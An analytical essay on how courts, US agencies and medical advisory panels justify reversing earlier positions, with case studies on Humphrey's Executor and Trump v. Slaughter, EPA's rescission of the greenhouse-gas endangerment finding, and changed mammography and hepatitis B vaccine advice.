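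The evidence that the precedent was unworkable has a similar problem. The majority listed recent disagreements among lower-court judges to show that nobody knew how to apply it. Sotomayor blamed the disagreements on the Court's own emergency orders. Her explanation cannot be complete, because one listed opinion dates from 2024 and another came before the May 2025 order, which put it on hold. But both came after *Seila Law*, which had made it unclear how much of the precedent survived. To show that *Humphrey's Executor* was itself hard to apply, the majority would need examples of confusion from the decades before the Court began to narrow it. Sotomayor notes that in those decades the Court had to return to the question of multimember commissions only once.

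Another sign is whether judges keep to the limits they set when they narrow a precedent. If Congress had followed the advice in *Seila Law* and given the consumer bureau several heads, the 2026 ruling would have invalidated that design too. Roberts and his colleagues may have meant only that the design was lawful under the precedents of the time. Still, a group that offers such advice while doubting the precedent behind it should state its doubts, or people will rely on a judgment that it already expects to withdraw.

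### An exception for the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve sets US interest rates, and its governors have the same kind of protection from removal as FTC commissioners had. If a president could fire them at will, he could press for low interest rates before an election, and investors might lose confidence that the bank would control inflation. The Court set the Federal Reserve apart early, in the May 2025 order, where the majority called it "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

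The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day as *Slaughter*. The case concerned a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire for cause. The Court ruled that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026). The vote was 5–4, and Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) adds that the majority upheld the governors' protection from removal without cause as constitutional.

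The Court gave a historical reason for the exception. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816, and the president never fully controlled either. Private stockholders chose the First Bank's directors, and the president could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. If the Constitution's meaning depends on what early Congresses did, as the majority held when it relied on the debate of 1789, then an exception for institutions like these follows.

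A skeptic would say the Court wanted to avoid a financial crisis and found some history to support that result. Besides setting interest rates, the Federal Reserve can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like the kind of executive power that led the Court to end the FTC's protection. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should benefit from the founders' worries about political interference, when other agencies regulate nuclear power and dangerous products. Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Cook* does warn that uncertainty about the Fed's independence could destabilize the economy.

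Worrying about consequences is not opportunistic in itself, and a group correcting an error may reasonably go slowly where the correction would do the most harm. But it should then say that harm is the reason and weigh harm in other cases too.

Future cases could show whether the Court is relying on history or on concern for the economy. If it is relying on history, it should let the president control the powers that the early banks never had, such as imposing penalties, even if investors object. It should also respect equally old arrangements that matter little to the economy. The evidence so far is mixed. Sotomayor cited a 1790 commission that managed the national debt and included the Chief Justice and the Vice President, neither of whom the president could fire from his main job. The majority gave this little weight, reasoning that the president could still have removed them from the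 commission. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the *Slaughter* opinion but not the part that left room for exceptions like the Federal Reserve.

### How often the Court overrules itself

Overruling is rare. Hennen (2026), in *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, a count for the Pew Research Center, gives these figures for the Court's terms, which run from October to the following summer:

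| Terms | Cases | Cases that overruled an earlier decision | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2024 | 1,471 | 21 | 1.4% |
| 1985–2004 | 2,209 | 44 | 2.0% |
| 1965–1984 | 3,269 | 69 | 2.1% |
| 1945–1964 | 2,531 | 30 | 1.2% |

The most recent period covers Roberts's first 20 terms. His Court has overruled precedents slightly less often than the one before it, though a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if the underlying rate had not changed. The count excludes *Slaughter*, which falls in the next term.

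These figures count against the idea that the present Court overrules unusually many cases, but they cannot show that it respects precedent more. *Dobbs* counts the same as a case about a minor point of procedure. The rate is also a share of all the cases the Court heard, and in most of those nobody asked it to overrule anything. A better measure of restraint would be how often the Court overrules a precedent when a party asks it to.

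The count of overruled decisions misses those the Court overrules without saying so. A decision is counted only if somebody identifies a later case that overturned it, which is easy only when the justices say what they are doing. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the president could in practice fire the heads of independent agencies, but *Humphrey's Executor* was still officially good law. If the Court had stopped there, the count would not have changed. An open overruling can also overrule other decisions implicitly. *A President Unbound* argues that *Slaughter* effectively overruled other cases besides *Humphrey's Executor*, and the 1958 decision in *Wiener* rested squarely on *Humphrey's Executor*. A court that wanted to look faithful to precedent could therefore keep its count low by narrowing decisions until they had no effect.

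Researchers could catch some of this by checking whether people who rely on a precedent still win. If litigants whose cases closely match an old ruling start to lose, the court has probably abandoned that ruling, even if its opinions say otherwise.

### Keeping a ruling for a new reason

When a court rejects a principle, it also has to decide what to do with the rulings that depended on it, which can number in the thousands. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. By then, federal courts had cited *Chevron* in nearly twenty thousand cases.

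Boeglin (2026), in *Old Rulings, New Reasons*, argues that courts should sometimes keep such a ruling and give it a new justification, which he calls reharmonizing it. He proposes three conditions:

- The original reasoning is no longer tenable.
- There is a plausible alternative legal basis for the ruling.
- The benefits of keeping the ruling outweigh the cost to the integrity of legal doctrine.

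The new basis has to be plausible, but it need not be the one a court would choose if it were starting over. Boeglin reports that the Roberts Court has taken a "dim view" of the practice, but he thinks it serves the purposes of stare decisis while allowing for judges' mistakes. The practice also makes clear whether, and why, a ruling still stands after its original reason has failed.

*Humphrey's Executor* easily meets the first condition, since not even the dissenters argued that the FTC exercises no executive power. For the second, the dissenters could cite the test from *Morrison* and a practice that Congress had followed since 1887. The third is harder to meet because, although keeping the ruling would have spared dozens of agencies an upheaval, the majority feared that the new basis for it had no clear limit and would let Congress shield much of the government from the president. The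 majority also accused the dissenters of keeping the parts of the precedent they liked and discarding the rest, which is a hostile description of what Boeglin recommends.

The obvious objection to Boeglin's proposal is that it preserves results the court no longer believes in. He concedes that it can distort the law by encouraging judges to accept a reason that is not the best one. A judge who signs such an opinion may also mislead people about what she thinks, and they will then rely on a ruling she would abandon if someone challenged it.

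This objection is strong when the court has concluded that the result itself is wrong. The *Slaughter* majority believed that the Constitution forbids the FTC's protection, so it could not honestly have offered a new argument for that protection. If it had wanted to spare people who relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, it should have called the ruling a mistake but kept it.

But a court can lose its reason for a result without learning that the result is wrong. Suppose a court upheld an agency's rule in 2010 only because *Chevron* required it to defer. Now that *Chevron* has been overruled, the court has no settled view on whether the agency read the statute correctly. If the agency's reading is plausible and companies have spent years complying with the rule, the judges can keep the ruling without affirming anything they disbelieve. They can say that the old reason has failed, give the new one,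 and leave it to a challenger to show that the result is wrong.

The proposal also gives judges another way to favor the results they like, because they can search hard for a new reason to save one ruling and let another fall. The two can be closely related, as with the Federal Reserve and the FTC. Congress confirmed the Federal Reserve governors' protection in 1935 after witnesses assured senators that *Humphrey's Executor* allowed it. The Court has now rejected that case but kept the governors' protection because of the history of the early banks, while the FTC's commissioners, whose protection came from the same line of laws, have lost theirs. That history may justify the difference. But a court that saves some results should explain why the others did not qualify, and it should be willing to accept the same explanation if the results were reversed.

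## US agencies that change position

Agencies will probably reverse themselves more often after elections now that presidents can dismiss the heads of more of them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the Supreme Court has gradually worked out what an agency must do under this rule when it changes its mind. Lawyers call the resulting test the change-in-position doctrine. It is the closest thing in American law to a general standard for a justified reversal, though courts do not apply it to their own reversals.

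### How the test developed

In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under a new president, it dropped the requirement. It had learned that nearly all carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the department's decision because it had never explained why it didn't solve the problem with detachable belts by requiring airbags. All nine justices agreed on that point. Since then, an agency has had to give a reasoned explanation for rescinding a rule, just as it must for adopting one.

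In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court set out how well an agency must explain a change of position. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, and then announced that it might penalize broadcasters for them. The Court upheld the change five to four. The majority held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and has good reasons for the new one, but need not show that these are better than its reasons for the old one. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that an agency should also have to say why it changed, including what was wrong with the considerations that had persuaded it before.

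In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new position on overtime pay because car dealers had relied on the old one and the department had barely explained the change. For decades the department had accepted that dealers did not owe overtime to service advisors, the employees who sell repairs to customers, and dealers had built their pay schemes around that position. The department reversed it in 2011. The Court did not decide which position was correct until the case came back in 2018, when it sided with the dealers.

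*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned DACA, a program that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The department ended DACA in 2017 because it considered the program illegal. Five justices held that the department should first have considered how people had relied on the program, and whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits.

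A new secretary had offered further reasons nine months after the decision, and the Court refused to consider them. An agency can expand on the reasons it gave at the time or make a new decision for new reasons, but it can't defend an old decision with new reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that these reasons came from the head of the department, not from a lawyer improvising in court. The majority's rule makes it harder for an agency to decide first and look for reasons later, but only if the agency publishes its decision before it has found those reasons.

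In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had told them what evidence to submit and then rejected their applications for lacking something else. The Supreme Court unanimously found that the agency's decisions were consistent enough with its earlier guidance, which had left the main questions open. It is fair that an agency doesn't have to explain a change when it never settled the question, but this also rewards agencies for being vague.

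Together, the cases give a court these questions to ask:

- Did the agency have a position, and has it changed it?
- Does it acknowledge the change?
- Does the law permit the new position, and did the agency give good reasons for it?
- If the change contradicts earlier factual findings or upsets serious reliance, did the agency deal with that in its explanation?
- Did it give these reasons when it made the decision?

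### The endangerment finding

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has twice reversed itself on whether to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires it to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in its administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

| Year | President | What EPA did |
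|---|---|---|
| 2003 | George W. Bush | Refused to regulate, arguing that the Act does not cover climate change |
| 2009 | Barack Obama | Found that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute |
| 2020 | Donald Trump | Set its own vehicle standards, relying on the 2009 finding |
| 2022 | Joe Biden | Turned down petitions to reconsider the finding |
| 2026 | Donald Trump | Rescinded the finding |

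The first reversal followed *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court rejected EPA's reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases. The Court held that these gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that EPA had to base its decision on whether they endanger people. The second reversal is EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, published on February 18, 2026, which also repealed every federal greenhouse-gas standard for new cars, trucks and engines.

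The repeal took effect on April 20 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). By then opponents had challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists 24 states, several health and environmental groups, 18 young people and an electric vehicle trade association as challengers. On April 22 the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that in mid-August those motions were still undecided and the main arguments still had no schedule. (Menton and Watts Up With That? both support the repeal.) Six months after the first lawsuits, the repeal was in force and the court had not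 yet considered whether it was lawful.

### Law, policy and the missing science

EPA relies mainly on legal arguments. It now reads "air pollution" in section 202(a) as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does, and not by changing the world's climate. It also argues that it should have considered the danger and the resulting standards together, instead of making a separate finding first. It also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize an agency to decide an issue of great economic and political importance.

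EPA's policy argument for the repeal is that the standards are futile. It estimates that eliminating all greenhouse gases from every vehicle in the United States, old and new, would reduce warming by about 0.037°C and sea-level rise by about 1.4 centimeters by 2100. The standards would achieve roughly half of that. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claims that the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs.

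When EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025, it also argued that climate science was too uncertain to support the 2009 finding. According to *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a critical analysis from Harvard Law School, EPA had relied largely on a report by five outside scientists working for the Energy Department. The National Academies of Sciences submitted a report on the evidence that emissions threaten health and welfare, and 85 climate scientists published a rebuttal of the five scientists' report. A federal court then ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and balanced membership.

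EPA dropped its scientific argument and said it had not relied on the report for any part of its decision. It wrote that its administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science, but it neither endorsed nor rejected any particular assessment. The 2009 finding had a scientific premise, that greenhouse gases are dangerous, and a legal premise, that the Act covers this kind of danger. EPA has rejected the legal premise and left the scientific one undecided.

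### Putting the repeal to the test

EPA acknowledges the change. It lists its own rules and court briefs that took the opposite view and says which of their arguments it now rejects.

It is much less clear that the law permits the new position. Like a lower court, EPA can distinguish *Massachusetts v. EPA* but cannot reopen it. EPA argues that the justices interpreted only a general definition of "air pollutant" and never decided what counts as "air pollution" in section 202(a). Kranz and colleagues reply that the Court held that EPA can regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, and told it to decide whether they contribute to climate change. That instruction would make little sense if climate change could not count as air pollution. EPA also made much the same argument in 2003, and the Court rejected its decision.

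Kranz and colleagues have the better reading of the 2007 case. EPA can point out that in 2014 the Court gave "air pollutant" a narrower meaning in another part of the Act, but in the same decision the Court called the vehicle standards a "modest step". EPA might still win, because the 2007 decision was 5–4, none of the five justices in the majority is still on the Court, and the present justices could narrow or overrule it.

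On this question, judges do ask whether the new view is better than the old one. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended *Chevron* deference, the Court held that judges must find the best reading of a statute for themselves. So if EPA has misread the Act, it will lose even if it explains its new position carefully. The lenient standard from *Fox* still applies to choices that the law leaves to the agency.

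The futility argument has some force, since high costs and almost no benefit are a good reason to repeal a rule. But EPA's case has gaps. EPA compares the 0.037°C effect on temperature with the variability in global temperature measurements between 2016 and 2025, which was 0.14°C. This shows that the effect would be hard to detect, but not that it would be harmless. A lasting rise in sea level can flood more houses even if it is smaller than the difference between one year and the next. EPA also calls the costs immense but says it did not rely on its own formal cost-benefit analysis. It makes an arithmetic error as well. It gives 0.09 centimeters as the effect on sea level by 2050 of eliminating all vehicle emissions, and 0.005 centimeters as the effect of halving them, which should be 0.045. The error doesn't affect the argument, but careful review should have caught it.

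A more basic problem is that the same argument would excuse almost any source of emissions, because if the world's emissions are divided into small enough parts, no part has much effect. EPA took this seriously in 2009, when it wrote that all contributors "must do their part" to avoid a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone ruins a shared resource because no one person's restraint would save it. The agency does not have to prove under *Fox* that its old answer was wrong, but under Breyer's stricter test it would have to explain why each of the many small contributors to a problem should do nothing about it.

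### Does the repeal contradict earlier findings of fact?

EPA has to explain the repeal more fully if it rests on new findings of fact that contradict the old ones. EPA's one-sentence summary of the change-in-position test mentions acknowledgment, reasonable explanation and reliance, but omits this duty. EPA maintains that the repeal is a legal decision that makes no new finding about climate change, but Kranz and colleagues think the futility argument is a scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter.

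Both sides are partly right. In 2009 EPA calculated that vehicles in the United States produced 4.3 percent of the world's annual greenhouse-gas emissions. In 2026 it calculated how much warming the country would avoid by eliminating those emissions. Both figures could be accurate, but EPA changed its view of how large a contribution has to be before it counts. That view is a judgment about what matters, informed by facts, and EPA's reason for it is that the 2009 finding accepted a smaller contribution than the agency usually required for local pollution.

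If EPA had kept its scientific argument, it would clearly have contradicted its earlier findings and would have had to explain why it trusted five scientists over the National Academies. By dropping the argument, it avoided the most demanding part of the test. Kranz and colleagues infer that the agency thought the argument would be vulnerable in court. If so, the test worked to some extent, because it kept a weak argument out of the final decision, though it did not change the result.

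### Relying on a rule the agency calls illegal

Some commenters on the proposal estimated that companies had invested $211 billion in complying with the standards and building electric vehicles. EPA replied that some of this investment came before the standards, and that companies remain free to carry on with their plans. But that freedom is of limited use to a firm that built a battery factory expecting the standards to bring it customers, because the repeal may take those customers away. EPA's stronger argument is that carmakers always knew the standards could change from one model year to the next. Its regulations also stated that the credits companies earned for cleaner cars were not their property.

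EPA's main answer is that reliance can't matter here, because if it has no power to regulate these emissions, it has no power to keep the standards for a few more years while people adjust. It says *Regents* is different because the Homeland Security Department accepted that it had some choice about how to end DACA. This gives an agency that wants to reverse itself quickly a strong reason to call its old policy illegal, since it can then treat the people who relied on that policy as having no claim to a gradual change.

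The argument works only if the legal ground succeeds. EPA says that each of its grounds is enough to justify the repeal, so a court could reject its reading of the Act and still consider futility. But if the court rejects that reading, EPA had the power to phase the standards out, and its reason for refusing to do so fails. The court should then send the decision back so that EPA can weigh reliance with the understanding that it can accommodate it.

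### Reasons that arrive late

The challengers also object to the timing of EPA's futility analysis. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, two groups, one made up of state attorneys general, asked the agency in April 2026 to reconsider because it had carried out the analysis after the public comment period closed. In July many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days on similar grounds. In their motion, which Menton (2026) quotes and ridicules in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, they object to "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". EPA says that commenters on the proposal submitted their own modeling, and that it updated its analysis to check their results.

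The challengers object that nobody outside EPA could check the new figures before the decision. *Regents* does not cover this complaint, because EPA published the analysis together with its decision. The complaint matters, but public comment is meant to let agencies improve their arguments in response to objections. If every improvement required another round of comment, no agency could reach a final decision.

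EPA proposed several grounds for its conclusion in 2025, lost confidence in some of them and reached the same conclusion based on the rest. A well-supported conclusion can survive the loss of one argument, but so can one that officials chose in advance, and the finished document will look much the same in both cases.

### What a well-written explanation can hide

The test works well for catching careless reversals, such as the Transportation Department's, which overlooked an obvious alternative, and the Labor Department's, which was barely explained. An agency can usually repair such faults, because a court that finds an explanation inadequate normally sends the decision back, and the agency may then make the same decision with better reasons. Competent lawyers can avoid the faults in the first place. The test therefore pushes agencies to explain their decisions well more than it pushes them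 to be honest about their reasons.

Courts occasionally question whether an agency's stated reason is its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Internal records showed he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had then looked for a department willing to request it. Five justices rejected his explanation as contrived. But the Court also held that political motives alone do not invalidate a decision, and it found the deception only because an unusual amount of internal evidence had come out.

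President Trump openly ordered a review of the EPA's endangerment finding on his first day back in office. Both the repeal and the original finding matched a president's political goals. In 2009 the EPA administrator, Lisa Jackson, said that the finding "follows President [Barack] Obama's call for a low-carbon economy", in a statement quoted in Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*. If a president's wishes discredit the repeal, they also count against the finding, so the evidence for each has to be judged separately.

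In 2020, during Trump's first presidency, EPA set vehicle standards under the same power that it now says it never had. It attributes the change to later legal developments, and two of the decisions it cites, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) and *Loper Bright*, do come after 2020. But its explanation is plausible rather than complete, because the other two decisions date from 2014 and 2015 and can't explain a change made after 2020.

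A better check is whether the government accepts its new reading of the Act where the results are unwelcome. Kranz and colleagues describe one such case. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a federal lawsuit that accused power companies of causing a public nuisance through their carbon emissions, because the Clean Air Act already gave EPA authority over those emissions. If the Act gives no such authority, energy companies could face these lawsuits again. The federal government has also sued states to stop them from bringing their own climate claims. Meanwhile EPA insists that the Act still prevents states from setting greenhouse-gas standards for new vehicles, while also saying that it no longer lets EPA set any. These positions may be consistent, because the two provisions are worded differently. But officials who believe the new reading on its merits should be willing to accept some of the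 lawsuits that follow from it.

### Elections and findings of fact

An agency can reply that it need not hide its politics. In a separate opinion in *State Farm*, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules. EPA cites this opinion and notes that climate policy was a major issue in the 2024 election. It also cites a 2012 decision in which the D.C. Circuit explained the Obama EPA's tighter lead paint rule partly by the change of president. The principle has helped both parties and is sound for policy. If voters elect a president who cares more about the price of cars and less about small reductions in warming, an agency with discretion may legitimately give price more weight.

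EPA takes the principle further, calling the election "an independent and sufficient basis for reassessing and revising legal interpretations". Yet it also says that the Act's meaning was fixed when Congress passed it and controls regardless of anyone's policy preferences. If so, an election can give new officials a reason to reexamine what the Act means, but its result is not evidence for a different interpretation.

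The legal ground also fits poorly with the argument from elections. A new administration could replace a policy judgment or a scientific finding after the 2028 election. But Kranz and colleagues point out that if the courts accept that the Act gives EPA no power over these emissions, only Congress could restore that power. An agency that cites the last election to defend its reversal is therefore asking for a ruling that the next presidential election could not undo. EPA can answer that voters also elect Congress, and that Congress should make a decision this large.

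An election does not change the answer to a factual question, just as it does not change the answer to a legal one. The winning administration has the right to appoint new scientists and to ask whether the old ones were mistaken, and sometimes they will have been. But the atmosphere's sensitivity to carbon dioxide does not depend on who won, so an agency that cites an election as its reason for a new finding has given no reason to believe it.

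But many official findings mix facts with values. To find that a gas endangers people, EPA must estimate what the gas will do and decide how much risk amounts to danger. Voters have a say in how much risk to accept, but not in the estimate. Agencies could make this distinction easier to respect by recording the two judgments separately. A new administration could then openly raise or lower the threshold for danger, and would need new evidence only to change the estimate.

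## Medical panels that reverse their advice

Panels that advise doctors also mix facts with values. They estimate how many deaths or illnesses a test or vaccine will prevent, then decide whether that justifies recommending it to everyone. Two American panels have recently changed their advice in opposite directions. The US Preventive Services Task Force, made up of 16 volunteer experts, now recommends breast screening for all women in their forties, after nearly 15 years of advising each woman to decide for herself. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had long recommended a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. In December 2025 it voted to leave the decision to parents if the mother tests negative for the virus.

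### Breast screening for women in their forties

The Task Force recommends a service with a grade of B when the benefit, after subtracting the harms, is at least moderate. A grade of C now means that the benefit is small, so doctors should offer the service selectively. The main harms of mammograms (X-rays of the breast) are false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies, and treatment for cancers that would never have caused trouble.

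| Year | Advice for women aged 40 to 49 | Effect on breast cancer deaths in trials | What models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Screening every one to two years (B) | 15% fewer | No models |
| 2009 | Individual decision (C) | 15% fewer | Starting at 40 instead of 50 cuts deaths by a further 3% |
| 2016 | Individual decision (C) | 8% fewer, possibly no effect | 8 deaths prevented per 1,000 women when screening starts at 40, 7 when it starts at 50 |
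| 2024 | Screening every two years (B) | No new estimate | 8.2 deaths prevented when screening starts at 40, 6.7 when it starts at 50 |

The trial estimates come from reviews that the Task Force commissioned, by Humphrey and colleagues in 2002 and by Nelson and colleagues in 2009 and 2016. The estimate was the same in 2002 and 2009, but the advice changed, mainly because the Task Force changed its view of whether the small benefit to women in their forties was worth the false alarms. Nelson and colleagues calculated in 2009 that doctors would have to invite 1,904 women in their forties to screening to prevent one death, compared with 377 women in their sixties. The figure for women under 50 in the 2002 review was similar, at 1,792. The 2009 panel also had new results from a British trial of about 160,000 women, and models suggesting that most of the benefit of screening came after 50.

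The Task Force had also changed what its grades meant. In 2002 a C meant that it made no recommendation either way. By 2009 a C meant a recommendation against routine use, so the announcement sounded as if the panel were telling women in their forties not to have mammograms. Cancer charities and radiologists protested, and some politicians called the advice rationing. The Task Force reworded it within weeks. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 made insurers pay in full for services graded A or B, but in the same act Congress told them to disregard the 2009 advice on mammograms.

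The 2024 reversal relies on models even more. Physician's Weekly's *USPSTF recommends breast cancer screening for women aged 40 to 75 years* reports a modeling study by Amy Trentham-Dietz and colleagues, in which screening every two years from 40 to 74 reduced breast cancer deaths by 30%. That figure covers 35 years of screening, so it doesn't show what the first ten years contribute. In the 2016 models, starting at 40 instead of 50 prevented one more death per 1,000 women over their lifetimes and caused 576 more false alarms. In the 2024 models, it prevented about one and a half more deaths and caused about 500 more false alarms. The balance of benefit and harm is somewhat better in the newer models, but not very different.

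The Task Force's two other reasons were that breast cancer cases among women in their forties had risen by about 2% a year from 2015 to 2019, and that Black women were about 40% more likely than white women to die of the disease. In its *Final Recommendation Statement*, the Task Force also called urgently for research on whether different screening strategies could help Black women.

Steven Woloshin and three colleagues replied to the draft in *The New USPSTF Mammography Recommendations* (2023). They pointed out that nobody had run a new trial of screening women in their forties since the previous recommendation. Deaths from breast cancer among younger women had been falling for decades, including in countries that did not screen them, which suggests that better treatment caused much of the decline. They also doubted that giving everyone the same extra screening would narrow the gap between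 Black and white women, because Black women often face delays and worse care after diagnosis.

The critics are right that there were no new trials, but an existing trial did produce new evidence. In 2020 the British researchers published results after 23 years of follow-up. Women invited to yearly screening in their forties had 25% fewer breast cancer deaths in the first ten years, but there was no significant difference after that. The review behind the 2024 advice made little use of this kind of evidence because it compared ways of screening with one another. It covered seven randomized trials and 13 other studies, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *USPSTF lowers recommended screening age for breast cancer to 40 years*.

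So the evidence shifted modestly in 2024, and the panel's standard probably shifted too. Neither the 2009 nor the 2024 panel showed that its predecessors had misread the trials. The benefit for women in their forties seems to be close to the border between "small" and "moderate", so reasonable people who agree about the numbers can still disagree about the grade. The Task Force did at least publish its evidence reviews and models, so critics could see how little the numbers had changed. It also posted the 2024 advice as a draft for public comment, as it has done with all its recommendations since the uproar of 2009.

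### A vaccine on the first day of life

Hepatitis B is a virus that infects the liver and can cause cancer decades later. About nine in ten babies who catch it at birth stay infected. Doctors test pregnant women for the virus, but the CDC recommended vaccinating every newborn. As Manatt's *ACIP Votes to End Universal Hepatitis B Birth Dose Recommendation* explains, this protected babies whose mothers had undetected infections and babies who might catch the virus from someone else at home.

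On December 5, 2025, ACIP voted 8 to 3 to end its recommendation that all newborns get a hepatitis B vaccine dose at birth (HHS, *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants*, 2025). If the mother tests negative for the virus, parents would decide with a health care provider whether and when to vaccinate. For babies who don't get the birth dose, the committee suggested waiting to vaccinate until they are at least two months old. It kept its recommendation to vaccinate at birth if the mother tests positive or her status is unknown.

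According to Scientific American's *CDC Formally Drops Guidance for Universal Hepatitis B Shots at Birth*, some committee members supported the change by arguing that babies of mothers who test negative for hepatitis B are at low risk and that vaccination should be an individual right, and some said that the safety data were limited. Fierce Pharma's *CDC's ACIP votes to change longstanding hepatitis B vaccine guidance for newborns* reports that Vicky Pebsworth, who presented the case for change, called the American policy an "outlier" among countries. The vice chair said the committee had to weigh public health against personal autonomy, informed consent and parental authority, according to Medical Economics.

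Little of this was new to the committee, whose earlier members knew that some rich countries vaccinate only the newborns of infected mothers and that most American babies are at low risk. The World Health Organization recommends a birth dose for all babies, so whether the United States is an outlier depends on which countries it is compared with. Parental authority is a value, and a new committee may give it more weight, just as the Task Force gave more weight to false alarms in 2009. But if that was the reason for the change, the committee didn't need to cast doubt on the vaccine's safety, which dozens of studies support.

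The best argument for the new policy is that if every test were accurate and every result reached the delivery room, a baby whose mother tested negative would gain little from getting the vaccine on the first day instead of at two months. So the disagreement is largely about how well testing works in practice. The CDC said that screening of pregnant women is highly reliable. *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply* (Chatlani, 2026) reports the objections of Nina Masters, a researcher at the health data company Truveta, who said that not every mother is tested, that screening is imperfect and that the universal dose was a safety net. Her first objection has limited force, because the committee still recommended the dose when a mother's status is unknown. Her second is stronger, because an infected mother with a wrong or misreported result counts as negative.

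In July 1999 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service asked doctors to postpone the first dose of hepatitis B vaccine for babies of uninfected mothers, because the vaccine contained a mercury-based preservative. The advice for babies of infected mothers stayed the same, but some hospitals stopped vaccinating newborns altogether. In Michigan a mother had tested positive, but her hospital received the result as negative. Her baby missed the birth dose and died of hepatitis B at three months old. One death doesn't establish how often such mistakes happen, but it shows how a rule that seems safe can fail when it depends on information reaching the right person.

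Defenders of the universal dose also overstate part of their case. They often cite a 99% fall in reported infections among adolescents since 1991, when the CDC first recommended vaccinating all infants. But the 1991 advice let doctors give the first dose at one or two months, and the firm recommendation to vaccinate within a day of birth came much later. The fall is good evidence for vaccinating children, but much weaker evidence for giving the first dose within a day of birth, which was the question before the committee.

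The committee also seems to have applied its standard of proof only to the existing advice. Members who wanted more safety data on the birth dose did not have better data showing that waiting two months was safer. A panel may demand stronger evidence than its predecessors did, but it should hold its new advice to the same standard.

The vote also did not follow the committee's usual routine. ACIP normally grades the quality of the evidence and works through a written framework covering benefits, harms, values and feasibility. Outside experts complained that the committee had made no such assessment before this vote. The committee had put the vote off twice, and when it took place, two members, Joseph Hibbeln and Cody Meissner, said the wording confused them, according to ContagionLive (2025).

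### Replacing the whole panel

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) and began appointing new ones. He said the old committee had too many conflicts of interest and that replacing every member would restore public trust.

As with the Supreme Court's reversal of *Humphrey's Executor*, the change of membership doesn't prove opportunism, but it matters whether the new arguments persuaded anyone who had held the old view. Kennedy had dismissed the members whose responses could have shown this. The closest substitute was Meissner, who had served on the committee more than a decade earlier, and he voted against the change.

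The Task Force can't offer this evidence either, because its members normally serve four-year terms and it updated its breast screening advice only every seven or eight years, so almost nobody voted on two versions. But members left a few at a time, as their terms ended, and nobody chose their successors for their views on mammograms. Almost none of the members who introduced the C grade were still on the panel that kept it in 2016, which is at least weak evidence that the grade did not depend on a few people's opinions. Because turnover is gradual, new members also have to argue with colleagues who remember why the panel decided as it did.

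Medical groups sued over the new ACIP. On March 16, 2026, the federal judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had not balanced the committee as the law requires and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside the committee's votes, including the one on hepatitis B. Murphy also blocked the CDC's January decision to cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

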